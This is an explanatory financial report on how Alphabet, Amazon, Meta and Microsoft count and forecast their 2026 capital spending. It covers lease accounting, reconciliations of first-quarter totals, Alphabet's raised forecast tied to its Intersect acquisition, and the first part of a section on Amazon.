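# The 2026 capital spending forecasts of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in April 2026

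## How the four companies count and forecast capital spending

On April 29, 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta (Facebook's owner) and Microsoft reported their results for the first quarter of the year. Each also forecast its 2026 spending on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. Amazon repeated its February forecast of about $200 billion, Alphabet and Meta raised theirs, and Microsoft gave its first figure for the calendar year. The forecasts total as much as $725 billion, most of it for the computing capacity that artificial intelligence (AI) requires.

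Adding the forecasts together is complicated because the companies do not all count the same things. They differ mainly in how they treat leases, and Microsoft also uses a different financial year from the other three.

### The basic terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets it will use for years. For these four companies, that mostly means data centers and the servers, chips and networking equipment inside them. Capex does not include wages, electricity or the fees a company pays to run its software on another company's machines. In its January results, for example, Meta (2026) listed spending on outside cloud providers among its ordinary expenses, separately from its capex forecast.

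A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the server's useful life, the number of years it expects to use the machine, rather than subtracting the whole price from that year's profit. Each year's share of the cost is called depreciation. Suppose a company pays $60,000 in cash for a server on January 1, 2026, and expects to use it for six years, after which it will be worth nothing. The full $60,000 counts as capex in 2026, but depreciation reduces profit by $10,000 a year from 2026 through 2031. If the useful life were five years, depreciation would be $12,000 a year. The company estimates the useful life itself and can revise it.

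When capital spending rises quickly, depreciation lags far behind. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capex in 2025 but recorded only $21.1 billion of depreciation, up from $15.3 billion the year before, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Most of the cost of its 2025 purchases will therefore reduce profits in later years, and its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors to expect depreciation to grow faster in 2026. On Microsoft's January 28 earnings call (2026), its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, similarly said that higher memory chip prices would affect capex, while their effect on cloud profit margins would build gradually as the equipment depreciates over six years.

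Microsoft also divides its capex by how long the assets last. The assets it calls short-lived are mainly GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing for AI, and CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server. They made up roughly two thirds of its capex in the last three months of 2025. The rest went to long-lived assets, such as data center sites, which Microsoft expects to bring in revenue for 15 years or more.

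Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capex. It falls as soon as a company pays for new equipment, whereas profit falls gradually as the equipment depreciates. Amazon's operating cash flow rose by a fifth in 2025, to $139.5 billion (Amazon, 2026). It spent $128.3 billion of that on property and equipment, which left free cash flow of $11.2 billion, down from $38.2 billion in 2024. Net income rose from $59.2 billion to $77.7 billion in the same year.

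Each company defines free cash flow for itself, and the capex it subtracts from operating cash flow is not always the capex it announces. For the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft announced capex of $37.5 billion and operating cash flow of $35.8 billion, which would make free cash flow negative. It reported free cash flow of $5.9 billion because it subtracts only the $29.9 billion of capex it paid in cash.

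Backlog is revenue from signed contracts that a company has not yet recognized, usually because it has not yet delivered the service. Google Cloud, the Alphabet division that rents out computing capacity, had a backlog of $240 billion at the end of 2025, 55% more than three months earlier. Microsoft's backlog, which it calls commercial remaining performance obligation, was $625 billion, and about 45% of it came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

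Companies cite their backlog as evidence that the equipment they buy will earn back its cost, but investors have questioned how strong that evidence is. On Microsoft's January call, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler noted that the company spreads the cost of its servers over six years, while the contracts in its backlog last two and a half years on average. Hood replied that shorter contracts for products such as Microsoft 365 pull the average down, and that much of the GPU capacity Microsoft was buying already had customers for most or all of its useful life. This answers the mismatch in dates but does not remove the risk that a customer will be unable to pay, which is greater when one customer accounts for nearly half of the contracts.

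Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own results or spending. The company may change it at any time and is not bound to meet it. Amazon estimated its 2025 capex at $125 billion (GeekWire, 2026) and spent somewhat more. Ashkenazi said capex is particularly hard to forecast because equipment may be scarce, suppliers may change their prices, and a payment may fall in one quarter or the next. Component pricing means what the companies pay for server parts, above all memory chips. A rise in these prices increases capex without adding any computing capacity.

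Scarcity, by contrast, limits how much a company can build, however much it is willing to spend. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, expected the company to remain short of supply throughout 2026, and Hood said Microsoft had more customer demand than it could serve. A company in that position is usually called compute-constrained.

### What each forecast counts

Accounting rules treat a rented data center as either a finance lease or an operating lease. A finance lease is close to a purchase and may, for example, run for most of the building's life. The tenant records the building among its own assets and the payments it owes as a debt. An operating lease is ordinary rent. None of the four companies includes operating leases in capex. The omission is large for Amazon, which took on $19.9 billion of assets under operating leases in 2025, nearly seven times what it took on under finance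 leases.

Amazon forecasts cash capex, which is the cash it pays for property and equipment minus what it receives from property sales and incentives. In 2025 it paid $131.8 billion and received $3.5 billion, leaving the $128.3 billion it used to calculate free cash flow. This measure excludes leases of either kind. Unlike the other companies' figures, Amazon's includes the warehouses and delivery network of its retail business, so GeekWire cautioned against comparing them directly. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, named robotics and low-orbit satellites alongside AI and chips when he explained the $200 billion forecast.

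Alphabet's capex is its purchases of property and equipment, which it also counts when it pays for them. Its 2025 accounts confirm this, since operating cash flow of $164.7 billion minus capex of $91.4 billion equals the $73.3 billion it reported as free cash flow. Alphabet's capex excludes finance leases, but this probably makes little difference, since Ashkenazi said that Alphabet builds most of its data centers itself and leases only occasionally.

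Meta adds the principal payments on finance leases to its purchases of property and equipment. Principal is the part of each payment that reduces the debt. In 2025 Meta bought $69.7 billion of property and equipment and repaid $2.5 billion of lease principal, for a total of $72.2 billion. Meta reasons that the two amounts together show how much property and equipment the business needs, whether it buys them or obtains them through a finance lease. Meta (2026) kept this definition when it raised its forecast in April, so the January and April ranges are comparable.

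Microsoft has the broadest measure of capex of the four. It includes the full value of a finance lease in the quarter when the lease begins, years before it will have made most of the payments. Of the $37.5 billion it reported for the last quarter of 2025, $6.7 billion was finance leases, mostly for large data center sites, and $29.9 billion was cash payments for property and equipment. The remaining $0.9 billion or so was probably equipment that had arrived but that Microsoft had not yet paid for.

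One building is enough to show how far apart these methods can be. Suppose that a company takes a new data center on a 15-year finance lease that begins on January 1. The lease has a value of $1.5 billion, and the company repays $100 million of principal every year, with interest on top. (In a real lease the principal payments usually start smaller and grow, but the total is the same.)

| Capex from the lease | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
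|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $0 | $0 | $100 million | $1.5 billion |
| Each of the next 14 years | $0 | $0 | $100 million | $0 |
| All 15 years | $0 | $0 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

If the company had bought the same building for $1.5 billion in cash, its capex would be $1.5 billion in the year of payment under all four methods. Under an operating lease, it would be zero under all four. Servers that a company buys and installs in a leased building count as capex under every method, so the methods differ only on what the company leases.

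The choice of method has a large effect on Microsoft's capex total and little effect on the others'. Finance leases made up 18% of Microsoft's capex in the last quarter of 2025, and counting only cash would have lowered the quarter's total by a fifth. Lease principal was 3.5% of Meta's capex for the year. Counting leases as Microsoft does would have added $2.9 billion to Amazon's purchases of $131.8 billion. Microsoft's method also makes its capex vary more from quarter to quarter, because a large lease can begin just before or just after a quarter ends. In January Hood told investors to expect lower capex in the following quarter, partly because of the timing of leases.

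Cash capex can also lag the delivery of equipment. If a server arrives in December and the buyer pays for it in February, the cost counts toward the next year's cash capex, even though the server may already be in use. The value of property and equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for grew by $10.2 billion during 2025, more than three times the value of its new finance leases. Amazon's payments for it will count toward capex in later periods.

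### Microsoft's calendar

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta report by the calendar year. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft's January 28 call covered its fiscal second quarter, October to December 2025. Its April 29 results covered its fiscal third quarter, January to March 2026, the same months as the other companies' first-quarter results.

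A forecast for calendar 2026 covers the second half of Microsoft's fiscal 2026 and the first half of its fiscal 2027, so none of Microsoft's annual totals will cover the same period. Checking the forecast requires adding up four quarters from two fiscal years, as does calculating Microsoft's spending in calendar 2025.

### Spending in 2025 and the first forecasts for 2026

Charles Fitzgerald, who tracks the four companies' capex on his blog Platformonomics, did that addition in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and got $118 billion for Microsoft in calendar 2025. The table shows his counts, the companies' own counts, and the forecasts the companies gave in January and February 2026.

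| Company | 2025 capex, company's own figure | 2025 capex, Fitzgerald's count | First forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128.3 billion | $134.7 billion | about $200 billion (February 5) |
| Alphabet | $91.4 billion | $91.5 billion | $175–185 billion (February 4) |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $115–135 billion (January 28) |
| Microsoft | reports by fiscal year | $118 billion | none for the calendar year |
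| Total | about $410 billion (*Financial Times*) | $416.4 billion | $490–520 billion without Microsoft |

The *Financial Times* total comes from The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026), which cites the newspaper. The gap between $410 billion and $416 billion seems to come almost entirely from how Amazon's spending is counted. Fitzgerald's $134.7 billion equals Amazon's purchases before any deduction plus its new finance leases. Using Amazon's net figure of $128.3 billion instead gives a total of $409.9 billion for the four companies.

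Some sources give a much lower total for 2025. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion, from Bloomberg's calculations, and a table in The Decoder adds up to $360 billion. The table lists only $65 billion for Microsoft, and subtracting the other three companies' own figures from Bloomberg's total leaves about the same amount. Microsoft's own method could not produce that figure for calendar 2025. The company reported $37.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025 alone, and the growth rate that Platformonomics gives for early 2026 implies about $21 billion for the first. Those two quarters total nearly $59 billion, which would leave about $6 billion for the six months in between. The $65 billion is most likely Microsoft's cash capex for its fiscal year to June 2025.

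The growth rate for 2026 depends on which count of 2025 spending is used. The Decoder uses the same 2026 figure for the four companies in its text and its table. Its text gives growth of 77%, based on the *Financial Times* count of 2025, while its table gives 101%. The larger 2025 count is the better base for comparison with the forecasts, because it treats Microsoft's leases the way Microsoft treats them in 2026. Spending on this scale is new for the industry by any of these counts. Bloomberg calculates that the four companies spent $31 billion a decade earlier.

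The first forecasts for 2026 already implied fast growth. Alphabet's range was about twice its 2025 spending. Ashkenazi said the money would go to AI models at the Google DeepMind research laboratory, consumer services and advertising, cloud customers, and ventures outside Google's main business, and that spending would rise over the year. Meta forecast growth of 59% to 87%, which it attributed to its AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and to its core business. Amazon's $200 billion forecast was 56% above its net spending in 2025 and well above analysts' expectations.

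The forecasts also differed in precision. Alphabet's range was $10 billion wide. Meta's was $20 billion wide, even though Meta planned to spend much less. Amazon gave a single round number qualified with "about", so it is unclear how far its spending could differ from that number before Amazon would consider the forecast wrong.

The totals published in February differed mainly because Microsoft had not forecast its spending for the calendar year, so anyone adding up all four companies had to supply a number for it. Angelo (2026), in *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors*, put the total at more than $630 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put it at about $650 billion and described this as what the companies "together have forecast", though only three of them had given forecasts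 for the calendar year.

Several estimates of Microsoft's 2026 spending were defensible. Four quarters of spending at the level of the last quarter of 2025 would have totaled $150 billion. Fitzgerald used an estimate of at least $140 billion. With $140 billion for Microsoft, the four companies' total is $630 billion at the low ends of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges and $660 billion at the high ends. Both published totals fall within that span, so the difference between them may not reflect any disagreement about what the companies would spend. The *Financial Times* had a lower February estimate of $610 billion, which leaves at most $120 billion for Microsoft, hardly more than what Fitzgerald counted it as spending in 2025.

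In April, Microsoft forecast spending of about $190 billion, $50 billion more than Fitzgerald's placeholder. Alphabet and Meta together raised their forecasts by $15 billion. Most of the apparent jump from the February totals to the April one therefore came from replacing an outsider's guess about Microsoft with the company's own forecast.

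## The record first quarter of 2026

From January to March 2026 the four companies spent a combined $130.65 billion on capital expenditures. *A.I. Spending Sets a Record, With No End in Sight* (2026), in The New York Times, reported this as another record, 71% above the same quarter of 2025. Roytburg (2026) gave the same total in *Google and Amazon’s biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes*, published in Fortune on April 30. Both articles compare the total to the cost of the Manhattan Project, so Roytburg may have taken the figure from the Times.

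The four companies don't publish a joint total, so any combined figure has to be added up from their separate reports. Amazon and Microsoft each report more than one figure that could be counted as capital spending. Depending on which figures are used, the total for the quarter ranges from just under $130 billion to more than $133 billion.

### The parts of the $130.65 billion

The first-quarter capital spending figures for Alphabet and Meta are straightforward. Alphabet spent $35.67 billion, nearly all of it on technical infrastructure. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi said about 60% of that infrastructure spending went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment, or roughly $21 billion and $14 billion. Meta spent $19.84 billion: $19.0 billion on purchases and $0.84 billion on principal payments on finance leases.

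Microsoft (2026) announced capex of $31.9 billion, which includes the full value of $4.7 billion in new finance leases. It also said it paid $30.9 billion in cash for property and equipment. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) gives what appears to be the same cash figure as $30.88 billion.

Amazon (2026) paid $44.2 billion for property and equipment and took in $969 million from property sales and incentives, for a net $43.2 billion. MarketBeat (2026), summarizing the earnings call, gave cash capex of $43.2 billion, while CoStar's *Tech giants defend AI spending, shell out billions more* (2026) reported capital spending of $44.2 billion.

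Alphabet and Meta together contribute $55.51 billion. Adding each pairing of the Microsoft and Amazon figures gives four possible totals.

| | Amazon, net of proceeds ($43.23 billion) | Amazon, gross purchases ($44.20 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with finance leases ($31.9 billion) | $130.64 billion | $131.61 billion |
| Microsoft, cash payments ($30.88 billion) | $129.62 billion | $130.59 billion |

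Two of these sums coincidentally come within $0.1 billion of the published total. Replacing Microsoft's announced capex with its cash payments lowers the total by about $1.0 billion, and leaving Amazon's proceeds in raises it by almost exactly the same amount, so doing both barely changes the total.

The Times most likely added Microsoft's announced capex to Amazon's net figure. Microsoft rounds its capex to the nearest $0.1 billion, so the true sum could be anywhere from $130.59 billion to $130.69 billion, a range that includes the Times's $130.65 billion. The sum that uses cash payments and gross purchases is about $60 million lower than the Times's figure, too large a gap for rounding to explain if the $30.88 billion figure is right.

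The growth rate is better evidence. By the companies' own measures, first-quarter spending in 2025 was about $17.2 billion at Alphabet, $13.7 billion at Meta, $21.4 billion at Microsoft and $24.3 billion at Amazon. The total was about $76.6 billion, so the increase to $130.65 billion is 71%, the figure the Times reported. Using Microsoft's cash payments and Amazon's gross purchases instead, the 2025 total would be about $72.7 billion and the increase would be about 80%.

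The $130.65 billion therefore mixes four definitions of capex, but the companies use the same four in their forecasts, so it is the right figure to compare with the full-year forecasts.

### Why another count exceeds $133 billion

Fitzgerald, on Platformonomics, counted more than $133 billion for the same three months. He used the same figures as the Times for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft and differed only on Amazon, which he put at $45.77 billion. As in his count for 2025, he added Amazon's new finance leases ($1.57 billion) to its gross purchases ($44.2 billion), without deducting the $0.97 billion of proceeds. These two choices raise the total by $2.5 billion, to $133.2 billion.

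The choice would have mattered little in the first quarter of 2025, when Amazon added only $54 million in new finance leases. In the first quarter of 2026, it added more than half the amount it had added in all of 2025.

Adding the leases brings Amazon closer to Microsoft's method, but the four figures are still not calculated the same way. Meta's leases enter the total only as Meta repays them. Equipment that a company has received but not yet paid for creates a larger discrepancy. The value of such equipment at Amazon grew by $9.9 billion in the quarter, almost as much as in all of 2025. Neither the Times's total nor Fitzgerald's includes it. If Amazon counted equipment on arrival and leases at full value, as Microsoft appears to do, its first-quarter capex would have been about $55.7 billion, nearly double the equivalent figure a year earlier.

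Microsoft, by contrast, paid out $30.9 billion in cash, more than its capex of $27.2 billion excluding leases. The difference of about $3.7 billion probably went to equipment that had arrived in earlier quarters.

### How much of a record it was

The quarter was a record on either count. Fitzgerald's total was 4% higher than in the last quarter of 2025, which implies about $128 billion for that quarter. The Times's narrower method would give somewhat less for that quarter, so its $130.65 billion for the first quarter of 2026 is also an increase. Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*, put the four companies' capex for 2024 at just over $200 billion. In the first three months of 2026, they spent nearly two thirds as much as in all of 2024, and nearly a third as much as in all of 2025.

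But the rise on the previous quarter was small, and it was uneven. The table uses Fitzgerald's count, including Amazon's finance leases.

| Company | January–March 2026 | Change on previous quarter | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $45.8 billion | +13% | +83% |
| Alphabet | $35.7 billion | +28% | +107% |
| Microsoft | $31.9 billion | −15% | +49% |
| Meta | $19.8 billion | −10% | +45% |
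| Total | $133.2 billion | +4% | +72% |

Alphabet's spending rose by nearly $8 billion from the previous quarter, but the four companies' total rose by only about $5 billion because the other three together spent less. Growth rates on Platformonomics imply totals of roughly $77 billion, $97 billion, $114 billion and $128 billion for the four quarters of 2025. The increases between those quarters were about $20 billion, $17 billion and $14 billion, all much larger than the increase in the first quarter of 2026.

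Part of the slowdown came from Amazon's spending on things other than data centers, such as warehouses. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing division, accounted for $41.5 billion of Amazon's capital spending, 31% more than in the previous quarter, while the rest of the company's spending fell from almost $9 billion to a little over $4 billion. If only AWS is counted for Amazon, the four companies' total rose by about 8% from the previous quarter instead of 4%. AWS's share of Amazon's capital spending was above 90%, the highest on record, compared with an average of 44% over the past ten years, so for this quarter at least, the retail business does little to distort the comparison with the other companies.

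Microsoft had told investors in January to expect lower capex. In April Hood attributed the fall to the normal variability of cloud construction and the timing of finance leases. Finance leases dropped from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion, accounting for $2.0 billion of the $5.6 billion decline. The other $3.6 billion came from lower outright purchases. Short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, made up roughly two thirds of capex in both quarters, so spending on them must have fallen too, by around $4 billion. Lease timing cannot account for that drop, because the leases were mostly for large data center sites.

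Microsoft's cash payments rose from $29.9 billion to $30.9 billion. Meta was the only one of the four whose spending fell on a cash basis. Microsoft's increase is weak evidence that it kept up its pace of buying, because much of the cash seems to have paid for earlier deliveries.

Fitzgerald was more critical than Hood. He noted that the drop was larger than Microsoft's drop a year earlier, which he thought the company had never fully explained, and he argued that a buyer that slows down takes a long time to regain its place in the queue. The numbers fit both accounts. A lull in deliveries is normal in construction on this scale, but it can also result from orders that a company did not place a year or more before. A lasting retreat seems unlikely, since Hood expected capex of more than $40 billion in the next quarter.

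Meta's results release does not explain the decline. Fitzgerald pointed out that Meta's first-quarter capex had also fallen in each of the previous two years, and he suspected that something in its budgeting slows investment at the start of a year. He was guessing at the cause, but the repeated first-quarter declines are a reason to give more weight to the comparison with a year earlier, which shows a 45% increase.

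### The quarter against the full-year forecasts

The four companies spent $130.65 billion in the first quarter, or 18–19% of the $695–725 billion total of their April forecasts for the year. An even pace would have required $174–181 billion. To meet the forecasts, they would have to average $188–198 billion in each of the three remaining quarters, about 44–52% more than in the first.

Spending followed almost the same steep course in 2025. The table compares the first quarter's share of each year's total, using the companies' own measures and Fitzgerald's count of Microsoft's spending in calendar 2025.

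| Company | First quarter's share of 2025 capex | First quarter's share of the 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 19% | 22% |
| Alphabet | 19% | 19–20% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 19% | 14–16% |
| Total | 19% | 18–19% |

In 2025, average quarterly capital spending over the last three quarters was about 45% higher than in the first, an increase within the range that the 2026 forecasts require. A slow first quarter therefore did not suggest that the companies would miss their forecasts. Meta is the exception because its forecast left an unusually large share of the year's spending for later quarters.

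The difference between the two years is clearer in dollars than in percentages. In 2025, spending in the later quarters exceeded first-quarter spending by about $35 billion on average. In 2026, it would have to exceed it by $57–67 billion, at a time when equipment was scarce. Higher component prices would account for some of the increase. The companies did reach the necessary pace, and by the third quarter Platformonomics counted more than $210 billion.

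## Alphabet: $180–190 billion

Alphabet's April forecast was $5 billion higher at each end than the $175–185 billion it had given in February. On the April 29 earnings call, Ashkenazi explained the increase by saying that the range now included investment related to Intersect, an energy and data center developer that Alphabet had bought in March. She did not attribute any of the increase to stronger demand or higher component prices.

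Before the results, analysts expected $179.3 billion for the year, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet postQ snapshot* (2026), so even the bottom of the new range was slightly above their estimate. Alphabet raised the forecast again in July, to $195–205 billion, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

### Why Intersect adds to capex

Intersect builds gas and renewable power plants next to the data centers and other large sites that will use the electricity. When Alphabet (2025) announced the purchase on December 22, Google already owned a minority stake in Intersect, and the two companies were building a combined data center and power site in Haskell County, Texas. The deal included Intersect's staff and several gigawatts of energy and data center projects in development or under construction. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The deal excluded the plants Intersect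 already operated in Texas and everything it owned in California.

Alphabet therefore bought mostly unfinished projects, which need more money to complete. Alphabet now includes Intersect in its accounts, so Intersect's spending on construction and generating equipment counts as Alphabet's capex. An independent Intersect would have had to fund this itself, and Google would probably have paid for the electricity over many years as an operating cost.

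Alphabet records acquisitions on a separate line of its cash flow statement, so capex does not include the price of Intersect. According to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, the purchase closed on March 10 for $5.9 billion and brought in $5.1 billion of property and equipment. The $5.1 billion is easy to confuse with the $5 billion increase, but Alphabet's first-quarter capex consists entirely of direct purchases. The extra $5 billion is most likely what Alphabet expected to spend on Intersect's projects between March and December, though Ashkenazi did not break it down.

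Alphabet had already agreed to buy Intersect when it made its February forecast, and Pichai mentioned the deal on the same call. The company presumably left the cost out of the forecast because the purchase had not closed. If Intersect accounts for the whole increase, Alphabet's forecast for everything else was still $175–185 billion in April.

### Demand as an explanation

Much of the coverage gave a different impression. S&P Global linked the higher forecast to demand for AI and cloud services and did not mention Intersect. *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026) also left out Intersect and reported the increase alongside Ashkenazi's remark about "unprecedented" demand for computing. Fortune (2026) took the higher figure as a sign of management's confidence in its strategy. Zacks (2026), an investment research firm, cited demand and Alphabet's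 $29.5 billion purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company, the day after the Intersect deal closed. Ashkenazi had mentioned Wiz as a drag on cloud profit margins, not as a reason for more capital spending.

The confusion is understandable, since Ashkenazi turned to demand in the sentence after she explained the new range. Demand was also partly why Alphabet bought Intersect. Axios' *Google parent Alphabet buys data center and energy firm in $4.75B deal* (2025) said technology companies were aggressively seeking power for their data centers, and Alphabet later told investors that Intersect would help it come to market faster. But Alphabet agreed to the deal in December, before the quarter in which its cloud backlog nearly doubled.

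The most likely reason that so many new orders left the rest of the 2026 forecast unchanged is that adding capacity takes time. Pichai said on Alphabet's February call that how far the company could close the gap between supply and demand in 2026 depended on what it had done in earlier years. By that reasoning, contracts signed in early 2026 would mostly affect spending in 2027. This can be only part of the explanation, because Alphabet raised its 2026 forecast in July.

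### The case for the spending as a whole

Alphabet justified its total spending mainly by the growth of Google Cloud, whose first-quarter revenue rose 63% to $20 billion. Growth in the previous quarter had been 48%. Sriram and Cai (2026) of Reuters reported that analysts had expected 50.1% and that the growth was the fastest since Alphabet began publishing the division's revenue in 2020. Ashkenazi said AI products, including access to the company's Gemini models, contributed most to the increase.

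Google Cloud's operating profit tripled to $6.6 billion, and its operating margin rose from 17.8% to 32.9%. The margin is useful evidence because it already reflects depreciation on the equipment the division uses, but most of the equipment bought in 2026 had yet to affect profit.

The backlog grew faster still, from $240 billion at the end of December to $462 billion at the end of March. At most $7.3 billion of the increase came from contracts with an original term of a year or less, which Alphabet had not previously counted. Without them, the backlog would still have grown by about 90%.

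Sales of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, contributed more. Cloud customers normally rent TPUs in Google's data centers, but Alphabet had now agreed to deliver the chips to a small group of customers for use in other data centers. It put the quantity at "multiple gigawatts", measured by the power the hardware draws. The backlog at the end of March included these sales.

Bank of America analyst Justin Post asked how much of the backlog's growth came from TPUs. Ashkenazi said only that ordinary cloud contracts still made up most of the total. That answer doesn't rule out TPU sales accounting for nearly all of the growth, because the backlog grew by $222 billion, less than half of its $462 billion total.

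The expected timing of the revenue suggests a smaller share. Alphabet expected to recognize just over half of the backlog, or somewhat more than $231 billion, within 24 months. That amount includes nearly all the TPU revenue, since Alphabet expected a small part of it in late 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. It also includes two years of revenue from ordinary cloud contracts.

The more of the backlog that consists of TPU sales, the less capex the backlog can justify. Alphabet has to own or lease equipment to fulfill a contract to rent out computing capacity, but a chip it sells is normally inventory, so the cost of making it should not count as capex.

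In connection with some TPU agreements, Alphabet also promised to backstop other companies' data centers and power infrastructure, meaning it would cover some of their obligations if they defaulted. Its maximum exposure across all its data center backstops was $28.4 billion at the end of March, up from $16.9 billion three months earlier, and it agreed to about $15.3 billion more in April. These commitments don't count as capex unless Alphabet ends up buying the assets.

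Pichai also said that cloud revenue would have been higher if Alphabet had been able to meet demand. He did not estimate the lost revenue, but the claim is plausible because existing customers were exceeding their initial commitments by 45%.

### How Alphabet divides scarce capacity

Michael Nathanson, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, asked Pichai how he decides which projects get computing capacity when it is scarce. Pichai said he starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train leading AI models, because the rest of the company builds on those models. Alphabet then makes long-range plans for its core businesses, including Search and YouTube, and for demand from cloud customers.

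To choose among these uses, Alphabet estimates the return on invested capital, or the profit relative to the money put in. Ashkenazi said in February that the company first sets its total spending, taking account of its cash flow and the health of its balance sheet, and then divides the money among its businesses. It considers both immediate and long-term returns.

Such estimates are easier to make for a cloud contract, which has a price, than for training a model, which earns money only through the products that later use it. That may be why Pichai treated training as the starting point instead of ranking it against the other uses.

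He did not say what share each business receives. The best available figure is Ashkenazi's February forecast that just over half of Alphabet's machine learning capacity in 2026 would go to Google Cloud. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked for an update in April and did not get one. If the February figure still held, Alphabet was keeping nearly half of that capacity for its own research and products while turning away cloud revenue.

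Selling TPUs could make the shortage worse if the chips would otherwise have gone into Google's own data centers. Pichai said some customers, such as financial trading firms, wanted the hardware on their own premises. He also said the extra volume gave Alphabet economies of scale that helped it invest in the next generation of chips.

### What the spending costs

Alphabet split its first-quarter spending on technical infrastructure 60/40 between servers and other infrastructure, as it had in 2025. Ashkenazi had said in February that the split for all of 2026 would be fairly similar. Applying it to the April range gives roughly $108–114 billion for servers and $72–76 billion for other technical infrastructure. The true amounts would be slightly lower because a small part of capex goes to offices and other assets.

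The split affects how quickly the spending reduces profit. Ashkenazi said a data center building may depreciate over 40 years or longer, whereas servers wear out or become obsolete much sooner. She warned in April that higher depreciation and operating costs such as energy would continue to weigh on profit. Depreciation rose 44% from a year earlier to $6.5 billion in the first quarter, after growing 38% in 2025.

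Much more depreciation was still to come, because Alphabet starts to depreciate an asset only when it is ready for use. At the end of March, it had $108.6 billion of assets that were not yet ready, up from $78.6 billion three months earlier. Most were unfinished data centers and other technical infrastructure.

Alphabet's free cash flow fell to $10.1 billion in the quarter, from $19.0 billion a year earlier. Operating cash flow rose 27% to $45.8 billion, but capex more than doubled. The free cash flow figure does not deduct the $33.6 billion that Alphabet spent on acquisitions and intangible assets, mostly for Wiz and Intersect. Alphabet raised $31.1 billion by selling bonds and bought back no shares, after spending $15.1 billion on buybacks a year earlier. Its cash and marketable securities ended the quarter almost unchanged, at $126.8 billion.

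### What remained for the rest of 2026

Subtracting first-quarter capex from the April range leaves $144–154 billion for the last three quarters.

| | Bottom of range | Top of range |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2026 | $180.0 billion | $190.0 billion |
| Spent in January–March | $35.7 billion | $35.7 billion |
| Left for April–December | $144.3 billion | $154.3 billion |
| Average per remaining quarter | $48.1 billion | $51.4 billion |
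| Increase over the first quarter | 35% | 44% |

This was a steep rise, but Alphabet had a similar one in 2025, when its average quarterly capex after March was 44% above the first quarter's. S&P Global said first-quarter capex in 2026 was a little below analysts' expectations because of the timing of chip deployments and construction, which would move spending into later quarters.

Some of the remaining capex would pay for equipment and construction that Alphabet had already received. At the end of March, it owed $24.1 billion for property and equipment, about a sixth of the remaining forecast spending.

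Alphabet could probably cover the remaining capex from its operating cash flow, with little left over. That cash flow was $128.6 billion in the last three quarters of 2025, and would have to grow by 12–20% over the same period of 2026 to match the capex. If it kept growing at the first quarter's rate of 27%, free cash flow for those nine months would be about $9–19 billion.

Alphabet's capex also leaves out a growing amount of rented capacity. Alphabet began only $0.2 billion of new finance leases in the first quarter, so including them in capex, as Microsoft does, would hardly have changed its total. But it had also signed leases, mainly for data centers, that had not yet begun. These start between 2026 and 2031 and require $75.6 billion in payments. Any that are finance leases will make Alphabet's capex harder to compare with Microsoft's once they begin.

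### The forecast for 2027

Ashkenazi said Alphabet expected its 2027 capex to "significantly increase" from the 2026 level. Douglas Anmuth of JP Morgan asked whether the company was on course to spend enough to serve its backlog. She replied that Alphabet was increasing capex to meet demand and would give a number on a later call.

The phrase is vague. Alphabet also used it for the increase in infrastructure investment from 2025 to 2026, when it expected total capex to double, but Ashkenazi did not imply that capex would double again. Alphabet's existing commitments are firmer evidence that heavy spending would continue. At the end of March, it had $332.4 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, $194.4 billion of it long-term. These were mostly for technical infrastructure and inventory, but also included energy contracts and content licenses.

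## Amazon: about $200 billion, unchanged

Amazon was the only one of the four companies to keep an existing forecast in April, and its figure was still the largest. The $200 billion forecast was already above the roughly $150 billion that analysts expected when Amazon announced it in February, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026).

Amazon's written guidance covers only sales and operating income for the coming quarter, so it has never included the forecast. Jassy first gave the forecast in a statement in the February results release, and the April release does not mention it. In its quarterly filing, Amazon said only that it expected to spend more in 2026 on technology infrastructure and its delivery network.

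### Demand and contracts

Jassy defended the spending in his April letter to shareholders. He wrote that Amazon was not investing about $200 billion "on a hunch", because customer commitments already covered a substantial portion of AWS's 2026 capex.

AWS's revenue rose 28% in the first quarter to $37.6 billion, its fastest growth in 15 quarters. Google Cloud grew 63%, but from a much smaller base, so AWS's year-over-year increase was slightly larger in dollars, at about $8.3 billion compared with $7.7 billion. Converge Digest reported in its account of the letter that AWS lacked the capacity to meet demand, so AWS could have grown faster with more equipment.

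AI still supplied only roughly a tenth of that revenue. AWS's AI business had passed an annual run rate (a year's revenue at the current pace) of $15 billion, compared with about $150 billion for AWS as a whole. Since most of AWS's capex was going to this small part of its business, Jassy's case depends heavily on the contracts for later years.

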